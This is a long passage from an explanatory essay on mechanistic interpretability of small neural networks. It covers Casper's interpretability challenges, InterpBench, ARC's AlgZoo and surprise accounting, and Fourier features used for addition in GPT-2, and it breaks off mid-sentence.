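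Nanda says his techniques were very specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis and are not much use on real models, though he hopes they might help explain how language models add. The network was unusually easy to interpret because it was small and its task was clean. He thinks people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He now works on language models and considers research on algorithmic toy tasks mostly exhausted, except where a task captures an important property of real models.

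Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, was more critical in a series of posts in early 2023. He wrote that Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their network worked. His first complaint was that researchers studying small networks rarely reported why they had picked a particular task or how many others they had tried, so some of the successes could have come from a larger number of attempts, the rest of which went unreported. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* calls such work "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

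Casper's second complaint would hold even if researchers reported every attempt. He thinks the hard part of interpretability is coming up with a good hypothesis about the mechanism, which is easy on a toy task because people already know a short program for it. But engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program for. If he is right, toy tasks are a different and easier kind of problem, and practising on them does little to prepare researchers for a network whose program nobody could guess. He compares studying toy tasks to having people write and study simple algorithms for modular addition and calling it progress in program synthesis, the field that tries to make computers write programs.

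Guessing the algorithm is less reliable than this argument implies, even on toy tasks. The network with constant attention did not use the Clock, and Wu and colleagues explained many permutation networks without invoking the matrix multiplication that a mathematician would expect. But in both cases, the researchers who corrected the first guess still had a complete formula for the task, so they could generate every input and recognise the right structure when they found it.

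Several readers defended toy problems. One replied that in a huge number of cases in science, solving a toy problem led to a theory that helped with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Another argued that toy problems isolate one part of the difficulty at a time and take few resources to repeat, so they suit new methods that aren't yet good enough to justify a large investment. Researchers can then discard the methods that don't scale.

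Casper accepted that basic insights can be valuable, but answered that toy work should eventually lead to tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He saw no clear trend toward this after six years of such research, and wanted researchers to concentrate on generating hypotheses automatically. A reader thought this was too demanding, given how useful human thought is, and suggested requiring only that human labour grow far more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. By that standard, a toy analysis done largely by hand could count as progress, provided that the same amount of handwork would be enough for a larger network. The modular-addition work doesn't test this, because almost all the networks were about the same size.

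### How far a chosen success should move the odds

The two sides are partly answering different questions, and a short calculation with invented numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose that one of two hypotheses is true. On the broad hypothesis, present methods can explain most small trained networks. On the narrow hypothesis, they work mainly when the analyst can guess the algorithm. Bayes's rule says how a success s should change the odds between them:

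$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid s)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{broad})}{P(s\mid\text{narrow})}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, depends on how the researcher chose the task. The methods might succeed on a randomly drawn task with probability 0.6 if the broad hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the narrow one is. On a task picked for its short, familiar algorithm, both probabilities are high, perhaps 0.95 and 0.8. A researcher might also try ten random tasks and publish one that works. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance of success in each. The last column of the table gives the resulting probability of the broad hypothesis for someone who started at 50 per cent.

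| Reported success | If broad | If narrow | Likelihood ratio | Probability of broad afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task drawn at random | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 86% |
| One task picked as tractable | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| At least one of ten random tasks | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 61% |

Success on a tractable task is only weak evidence against the narrow hypothesis, which also predicts that success. Even if the explanation is entirely correct, we may learn little from it about the next network.

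Ten independent successes on tractable tasks would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.6, almost as much as one success on a random task. But much of the work on grokked networks uses the same few group operations, and later papers reuse the basis from earlier ones, so ten papers provide far less evidence than ten independent trials.

A failure on a tractable task would be much more informative than a success. With the same numbers, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.05/0.2, or one quarter, which lowers the probability of the broad hypothesis from 50 to 20 per cent. Toy tasks are therefore a reasonable way to reject a method early, which is roughly the purpose their defenders have in mind.

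A single success is enough to prove Nanda's claim that an unexpected algorithm can be recovered, however the task was selected. Casper's objection applies to anyone who concludes from such a success that recovery usually works. To support that conclusion, someone other than the analyst has to pick the task.

### A hidden rule for handwritten digits

In February 2023, Casper trained two small networks on rules he had made up, published the weights, and challenged others to recover each rule as a program and explain how the network applied it. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge within months and the second with reservations.

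The first network sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes unrelated to the digit shown. Casper withheld the rule and the correct labels. He revealed that the network was right on 95.58 per cent of test images, that one sentence could describe the rule, and that a certain image of a handwritten 1 might help.

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started with the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer. The activations form a V when plotted along their first two principal components, with class 0 images at the corner and class 1 images along the two arms. They then generated the input image that most strongly activates each neuron. Many of these images looked like the digit 1, and many others looked like a 1 with dark and light swapped.

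This suggested that the network measures how much an image resembles a 1, so they placed Casper's hint on the plot and found it at the far end of one arm. The image at the end of the other arm was a handwritten 0, which didn't help them. Then they tried the negative of the hint, and it matched the second arm perfectly. After trial and error with similarity measures, they settled on subtracting one half from each pixel of the hint, multiplying the result by the corresponding pixel of the image, and adding up the products. Images with a middling total belong to class 0, and images with a high or low total to class 1. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images.

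Casper had written his rule differently. He measured the distance between an image x and the hint c by adding up the absolute differences of their pixels, and put images at a middling distance in class 0. The two rules are nearly the same, because if every pixel of c is either 0 or 1, then

$$\sum_i|x_i-c_i|=\sum_i c_i-2\sum_i x_i\big(c_i-\tfrac12\big).$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on x, so a small distance always means a high total. (The match is approximate for real scans, which have some grey pixels.) Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had therefore recovered the rule, and Casper confirmed it.

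They also tested their hypothesis about the mechanism, that 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and the remaining 121 do nothing. Setting the 31 neurons to zero pushed almost every image into class 1, but this result was misleading because these neurons' baseline is below zero, so zero is not a neutral value. Setting each of them to its minimum instead reduced performance to chance on images that resembled the negative and barely affected performance on the others.

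Finally, they used causal scrubbing, a test that replaces each activation with the same neuron's activation on another image. The other image is chosen so that, if the hypothesis is correct, the replacement should change nothing important. Between 93 and 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same.

The hint makes it difficult to say how much of this came from the weights. The researchers got the idea of a 1 and its negative from the generated images, and the exact image from the hint. Casper regrets including the hint, because with it one person found the rule by playing with the network, without any interpretability methods. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it, but nobody can check this. He still counts the result as a clear win, and it meets his main condition, since the solvers had no say in the task. However, a person had invented the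 rule and could state it in a sentence.

### A transformer without the expected program

The second challenge was closer to modular addition. Casper reused much of Nanda's code to train a one-layer transformer on pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with half of the pairs as training data. The output is 0 or 1. He published the correct labels and the network's labels as two pictures, each a grid of 113 × 113 points with the numbers in their usual order. The analysts therefore knew the function's value on every input and the order of the tokens. They did not know the program behind it, which worked like this:

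1. Start with z = 0. Add 3 if x² < 200√y, and subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.

2. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.

3. If y < 133 − x and z is below −3, add 5.5.

4. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x = 30, the second step contributes −1. If y = 20, the first step contributes −2, so z is −3 and the label is 0. If y = 21, the first condition also holds, so z rises to 0 and the label becomes 1. No textbook contains this rule, and an analyst would be very unlikely to guess its constants from a picture.

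Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried several standard techniques before one worked. They replaced the attention weights with their averages, which left 92.9 per cent of the network's labels unchanged. The activations after the attention layer are then a sum of one contribution from x and one from y. Two directions in these activations nearly determine the label. If A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ are lists with one number per token, the label is 1 when

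$$A_1[x]+A_2[y]>s\quad\text{and}\quad B_1[x]+B_2[y]>t,$$

where s and t are fixed thresholds. The MLP does little more than combine the two conditions. Four lists of 114 numbers thus reproduce at least 91.5 per cent of 12,769 labels. In a causal-scrubbing test of the full network, about 94 per cent of the labels survived.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture in compressed form and filled in the gaps from neighbouring points. If so, the weights don't contain Casper's program, and no one could recover it from them. They did not consider this a failure of interpretability. In their view the aim is to learn what the network does, and they doubted that knowing the original program would improve predictions of its behaviour. Each challenge had taken the two of them about 24 working hours, plus several days for the tests and the write-up.

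Casper accepted the solution with a qualification, because it didn't include the program he had asked for. He writes that he could have rejected it, since one purpose of the challenge was to show that recovering the program is hard. He was more pessimistic than the solvers, concluding that if networks mostly interpolate between examples outside a few selected tasks, researchers should not expect to find something like the Clock in them, and even an excellent explanation of a network may reveal little about the subject it was trained on.

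One network is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, especially as Casper designed its rule to be awkward. He objects to the preference for tractable tasks, but choosing an awkward task can bias the result in the opposite direction, because a rule made of arbitrary constants offers little structure for a network to learn beyond a table. The result still shows that a network may not compute a function by any program a person would write, even when the function is completely known.

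Casper also noticed that the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries in the picture, though it had learned the irregular horizontal bars very well. He considered this unexplained, but the one-hot inputs suggest a reason. The bars come from the second step of the rule, which depends on x alone, and the embedding can store any list of 113 values, whether or not a formula generated them. But the network gets a curve right only if the contributions of x and y cross a threshold at the correct place for every pair.

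*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, by another researcher, offers a different explanation of the same transformer. This researcher had Casper's program and used its inequalities to label the plots. Each row of the picture (one value of x) has one of six patterns: a single colour, one change of colour from left to right (in either order), or two changes. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the pattern for x and compares y with one or two cutoff points. Neurons implement this by colouring part or all of a row in one colour. Four of the 1,024 neurons, which the researcher had deliberately selected, reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's labels on their own.

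The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because both involve looking up a value for x, adding a value for y and comparing the total with a threshold. Whether to call this a coherent algorithm or a compressed memory is partly a matter of wording, and the second account's author later suggested that a network could do both, using rules for the rows and interpolation for the cutoffs.

The two interpretations differ on attention, and a measurement favours the second. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to find nothing interesting in the varying attention weights. But with all eight heads fixed at their average attention weights, agreement with the original network was 92.9 per cent, and letting two of them vary while the other six stayed fixed raised it to 98.9 per cent. The second researcher thinks these two heads carry information about y. This would also help explain the mistakes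 at the curves, because a simple linear readout after the attention layer recovered x every time but y only 78 per cent of the time.

The same researcher points out that interpretability has no solution manual. If the second account is right and the first is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing. The second account did not go through that test. It was checked with a transformer with handmade weights that reproduces Casper's labels exactly, which shows that an algorithm of this sort can work but not that the trained network uses it. Hiding the answer from the analysts therefore helped with the first challenge, where Casper could compare their rule with his own. It helped less with the second, because Casper knew the rule he had trained the network on but knew no better than anyone else how the network computed it.

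### Networks with a planted algorithm

A researcher can know a network's mechanism in advance by building it in. The tool Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which component carries out which step. The resulting networks are poor substitutes for trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that most of the compiled networks' weights and activations are zero, and that these networks never store more features than they have dimensions, whereas researchers believe trained networks often do. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting properties that real networks lack.

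InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers meant to be more realistic. For 85 of them, the planted algorithm is a small program of the kind Tracr compiles. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an earlier collection. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of an algorithm that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right person's name.

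The researchers first assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer. They then make matching swaps in the program and the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same output as the program after each swap. Méloux and colleagues used these swaps, called interchange interventions, as a test.

This alone does not stop components without a counterpart in the program from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network has three components, only one of which has a counterpart. The other two can still affect the output as long as the total is correct, because training never intervenes on them. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. They swap the activations of components without a counterpart and penalise any resulting change in the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of intervention gave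 the right result every time on held-out data. Without the second penalty, some components that should have been irrelevant had large effects.

Because the answer was known, the researchers could score methods that search automatically for the components a network uses. One method, ACDC, clearly outperformed a rival, whereas earlier comparisons on networks without a known answer had not shown which was better. This is useful progress, but it tests less than the modular-addition analyses attempted. A method passes if it identifies the right heads and MLPs, even if it doesn't find the basis in which their activations are simple or the steps they carry out. Those are the parts for which analysts of the Clock and the permutation networks relied on prior knowledge.

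In an exchange with one of InterpBench's creators, a critic objected that researchers can't be sure a network trained in the ordinary way has learned the expected algorithm, but if they force it to learn one, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. Planted algorithms are also programs that a person or a language model wrote beforehand, so they are the kind of mechanism that Casper says people can guess.

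Gupta and colleagues have a partial answer. The weights in their networks are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are. For each of 11 tasks, they also used ACDC to choose components to remove from three networks: the compiled one, their own, and one trained normally. After the removals, the accuracy of their networks tracked that of the normal ones more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's did. This shows that a search method behaves similarly on their networks and normal ones, as a benchmark for search methods requires, but not that ordinary training would arrive at similar algorithms. The critic seems right that such benchmarks are valuable but that a high score on them can't replace careful checks on each new network.

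### Puzzles from 2025 and 2026

Casper's group hid trojans in image networks for its next competition, which ended in March 2024. A trojan is a planted trigger that makes a network give a chosen output. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries for new methods of finding the triggers. Finding a trigger is closer to a practical safety problem than recovering a formula, but an entrant can do it without explaining how the network computes its output.

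The trading firm Jane Street withheld far more in a puzzle it published in early 2025. It released a complete network, including the weights, without saying what the network was for. According to *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the output was 0 for almost every input, so running the network on examples revealed very little, and the makers weren't sure anyone could solve it. The puzzle page included one hint, to start with the last two layers, and credited two solvers.

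People who discussed the puzzle online after Jane Street explained it described the hidden function as a slightly faulty version of MD5, a well-known procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length code. One participant recalled recognising additions, logical operations and a repeating set of constants in the layers. This person first took the network for a deliberately weak cipher and repeatedly got stuck, but made progress after going back to existing algorithms. If these accounts are right, solvers were told neither the task nor the algorithm, but recognising a published algorithm was still a large part of solving the puzzle. Jane Street had also designed the network instead of training it to find a solution, so solving the puzzle is better evidence that people can decode a disguised program than that they can explain what a network has learned.

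Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that began in 2026, uses trained networks and withholds less information. Entrants know the task and have to find the algorithm. One of the networks counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), two transformers without MLPs find the largest number in a list, both with 100 per cent accuracy. The first has one attention layer and reads single digits. The second has two layers and reads numbers up to 99 as separate digits, so it has to combine tens and units before it can compare the numbers.

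These puzzles test whether an analyst who knows a model's task can work out its mechanism, though an entrant who had read Gross and colleagues' work on models that find the largest of four numbers would start with a strong candidate. The organisers also chose tasks that short programs can solve, so a milder form of the selection problem remains.

Success would be stronger evidence if different people chose the tasks and interpreted the networks. The first group could draw tasks at random from a wide class, rename the tokens, train the networks normally and keep both the function and the renaming secret. The analysts would register every network they attempted, so that failures counted too. They could then show their understanding by predicting a network's errors, or its behaviour after a change to its weights, before anyone ran it. These predictions could be scored without knowing the true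 mechanism, which would partly avoid the difficulty in Casper's second challenge. ARC's *AlgZoo* also scores explanations by how well they predict a network's behaviour, specifically the loss of very small networks that nobody has yet interpreted.

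## Small networks with a known task and no known algorithm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo in January 2026 as a set of test cases for attempts to explain a network completely. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with 131,072 in the MLP weights alone of Nanda's modular-addition transformer. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

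AlgZoo covers four families of tasks. ARC has spent by far the longest on one, finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the answer is position 0, counting from 0. An analyst knows this task completely and can easily write a program for it, such as one that goes through the list keeping track of the two largest numbers so far. But the network may work differently, and comparing sizes doesn't suggest an obvious basis for analyzing it. Modular addition does, because it is a convolution, which the Fourier basis splits into separate multiplications.

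The networks are recurrent, like those that MIPS works on. With a hidden state h of d neurons and a list of n numbers, the equations are

$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big),\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

The matrix W^hi maps the new number into the hidden state, W^hh maps the old state into the new one, and W^oh maps the final state to one logit per position. Together they have d + d² + nd parameters. Each number is input as a scalar instead of a one-hot vector, so there is no token order to recover. ARC tests the networks on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and asks why their accuracy is high.

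### Deducing the accuracy from the weights

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but gives an example of the difference. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the first hundred inputs tried all give 1. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs, until there is a structural reason to expect the other inputs to give 1 as well.

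The performance bounds that Gross and colleagues proved are loose because they allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of a network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes making mechanistic estimates without proof, by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, much as one would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, tried this on Gross and colleagues' transformer for finding the largest number, and his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

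One could make a crude estimate, without any analysis, that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10 per cent of the time. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways. The simpler is to compare an estimate's squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Running a network with 16 neurons on 1,000 lists of ten numbers takes just under 3 million multiplications and, if the network is right about 95 per cent of the time, typically gives its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

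The other measure is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An observation that had one chance in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself (how many things had to work out for no apparent reason) plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, the total of explanation and remaining surprise falls to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true. Checking this takes 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for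 the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pairs of AND and OR gates. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, at which point there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The weights set an upper limit, which is 13,824 bits for a network with 432 parameters stored at 32 bits each. By this rule, a lookup table can be a perfectly good explanation, as long as no other explanation has less surprise. This matters for networks like the second one in Casper's challenges, which may have memorised much of its table.

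The bit counts depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR. A comment on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concedes that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

### Ten parameters and six regions

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two neurons and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0, written Δ, should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₁ > x₀.

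ReLU neurons without constant terms make Δ a function with a few flat pieces, divided by lines that start at the origin. An analyst can therefore check the pieces one by one. ARC first rescales the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, so that the input weights are 1 and −1. Take the case where x₀ is positive. After the second number, the two neurons hold

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-r\,x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}(s\,x_0-x_1),$$

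where r is at most 1 and s is at least 1. The output weights multiply the first by −α and the second by β, both positive, to give Δ. There are three regions:

- If x₁ is above s·x₀, only the first neuron is active. Δ is negative, which is correct.
- If x₁ is below r·x₀, only the second neuron is active. Δ is positive, which is also correct.
- In between, both are active and Δ = (αr + βs)x₀ − (α + β)x₁. The sign is right everywhere only if the two coefficients are equal.

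When x₀ is negative, there are three more regions of the same kind. After training, the two coefficients in each middle region were equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted very slightly from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong only between the two lines. Normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is the angle this gap covers as a share of a full turn. That is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of lists.

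ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits, a comparison of coefficients in each of the four outer regions accounts for 4, and the two near-equalities account for about 22. (In the derivation above, the four comparisons follow from the four size checks, so 36 bits may be enough.) Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate, so the total plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

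The explanation also leads to a better network. If r and s are both 1, the neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and subtracting the first from the second gives x₀ − x₁. With the four weights in W^hh set to 1 or −1 accordingly, and output weights of 1 and −1, the network is always right.

### Approximate symmetries in the 32-parameter network

The next network has four neurons, takes a list of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region is already a poor explanation for a network of this size. The on-off pattern of the neurons at the first step depends only on the sign of x₀, but each of the two later steps allows up to 2⁴ = 16 patterns, giving up to 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 combinations. Many of these can't occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the length of the list, and so does the surprise of an explanation that checks each one.

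ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one calculation could replace several. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

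### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The same count allows up to 2¹⁴⁵ combinations of on-off patterns, so ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state instead. It began with neurons 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 and −1, and they update roughly as follows:

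$$n_2\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(n_2+n_4),\qquad n_4\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4).$$

Let m be the sum n₂ + n₄ before the new number x arrives. Neither neuron can be negative, so neuron 2 becomes m. Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − m), the amount by which x exceeds m, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of m and x. Since the sum starts at 0, it always equals the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which x raised it.

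Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x), the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(n₂ − x). Because neuron 2 lags one step behind, this is the gap between the latest number and a maximum that leaves out the number just before it. The table follows neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 through the first three steps.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
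|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

At the end, adding the latest number, 0.3, to neuron 7's value gives 1.2, the maximum. Adding it to neuron 6's value gives 0.5, the largest number apart from 1.2 and therefore the second-largest.

Neuron 1 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x). The first four terms add up to the earlier maximum, leaving out the number that was then second to last. That number is now third to last, so neuron 1 holds the gap for a maximum that leaves out the third-to-last number.

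ARC extended this pattern by hand into a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. The maxima alone don't determine the answer, so a network also needs information about where the second-largest number was. For example, the lists [0.5, 1.2, 0.3] and [0.3, 1.2, 0.5] both give the maxima 1.2, 0.5 and 1.2, but the second-largest number is at position 0 in the first list and position 2 in the second.

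The main gap is how the trained network gets this information. The five neurons above have few strong connections, but most of the other eleven are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade network. The weights are also only approximately 0, 1 and −1, and the resulting errors grow for neurons that depend on several others. ARC has no adequate estimate of the accuracy and has posed finding one as an open challenge. It would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major research breakthrough.

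### What readers found

Two readers of ARC's post took up the network. One fitted the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state with the formula

$$a(\delta)\,M+b(\delta)\,\max(S,0),$$

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. The coefficients a and b differ from neuron to neuron and change with δ in regular patterns. The fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variance overall, and about 95 per cent for some subsets. This reader understood only partly how the weights produce these patterns, had not looked at ten of the neurons, and did not know how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

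When the other reader, Martin Keane, set all inputs except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral over successive steps, and that the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. A second signal, about a quarter as strong, indicates which of the two largest numbers comes first.

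A spiral makes sense in a recurrent network because each step multiplies the state by the same matrix as long as the same neurons stay active. Repeating that multiplication can rotate the state while stretching or shrinking it. The angle then indicates how long ago an important number arrived. If this account is right, the network does use a kind of circle, and the basis that reveals it comes from the network's weights rather than the mathematics of the task.

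Someone replied asking Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. He responded with code that records which neurons are active after the two main numbers arrive, then combines the remaining steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. Three directions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent when it comes second.

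Keane wasn't sure that he had followed the brief, and his simplification leaves out the source of the network's errors. The code includes only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes with those two alone. The real network gets 4.7 per cent of lists wrong, so the errors must come from the other eight numbers. An estimate of its accuracy has to predict how often those eight interfere.

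### Progress since January 2026

ARC's researchers have since beaten sampling on a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cumulant propagation. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages and covariances of the activations, along with higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

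These networks had random weights and no recurrence, so the result doesn't meet the AlgZoo challenge. An analyst can mostly rely on an untrained network having no structure, whereas AlgZoo's networks are difficult because training has given them structure. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which allows patterns to build up.

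One of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates, but it is about random networks too. ARC's list of posts in late September 2026 included no follow-up on AlgZoo.

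ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. It imagines a formal description, which may be as large as the network and as hard to understand, that another algorithm uses to calculate the estimate. Such a method would have to find the structure itself, without needing an analyst to recognise a Fourier wave or a running maximum. Nobody has yet found the structure of the 432-parameter network, by hand or automatically.

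### The missing basis and the stricter standard

Some of the contrast with modular addition comes from different standards of success. Nanda and colleagues measured their network's accuracy by running it rather than deducing it from the weights. Their account would not amount to full understanding in ARC's sense, because it does not fully explain some neurons and the ReLU step. Yip and colleagues later derived that step for related networks but could prove only a loose bound on its error.

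The 432-parameter network would not meet even the looser standard. The first reader's 99.2 per cent is as high as many of the figures for modular addition, but it describes only four neurons, and nobody has set out the steps by which the whole network reaches its answer. Bau Lab asks only for the algorithm in its puzzle about finding the largest number in a list, and everything known about the 432-parameter network would still not meet that requirement.

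A network can sometimes be explained without a ready-made basis. ARC had none for any of the three AlgZoo networks and judged all three by the same standard, yet it explained the smallest completely by checking six regions. A good basis becomes important when there are too many regions to check, because it lets an analyst describe many neurons at once. In modular addition, ten Fourier directions summarised the output weights of 512 neurons. ARC made the progress it did on the third network because five of its neurons were already simple in the ordinary neuron basis, but it had nothing similar for most of the rest.

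The network may also be hard to explain because it has too few neurons for its task. It has only 16, needs nearly all of them and still makes mistakes, while the modular-addition network did better after the researchers removed everything outside the key frequencies. A wider recurrent network, trained until it almost never erred, might have a cleaner mechanism. If it were just as hard to explain, a shortage of neurons could not be the reason, and the missing basis would be a more likely one. Researchers could test the standard separately by trying to estimate the modular-addition network's accuracy mechanistically, using less compute than sampling. Someone who knows the Clock or the Pizza would start with both a basis and an algorithm, so the lack of either could not explain a failure.

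## Periodic features in language models: what was looked for and what was found

Analysts of a language model usually start without knowing the task, the basis or the algorithm. Addition is a partial exception, because models trained on ordinary text learn it and every analyst knows the correct answers. Nanda hoped his Fourier techniques might still be useful there. Some researchers have since looked for waves in language models because toy networks had used them. Others ran a general search over a model's activations and then recognised circles or curves in the results.

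### Looking for waves in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. GPT-2-XL has a separate token for every number up to 520, so the researchers could put these tokens in numerical order and apply a Fourier transform, as in the toy networks. They transformed the embeddings and each layer's contribution to the logits. The prominent high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 tokens.

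The correct answer to the question above is 108. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118, so it can determine the last digit but not the size. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 still has a value of 0.993 at 118, so it gives the size only roughly. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model uses slow waves to narrow the answer to a range and fast waves to select a number within it.

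They tested this by removing either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both.

| Accuracy after removal (originally 99.7%) | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| From attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| From MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| From both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Without the MLPs' slow waves, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the attention layers' fast waves, they were off by less than 6.

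The periods themselves are weaker evidence about the algorithm, because any network that keeps track of last digits will have them. Take a function that is 1 when the number n ends in the digit d and 0 otherwise. With u = 2π(n − d)/10, it equals

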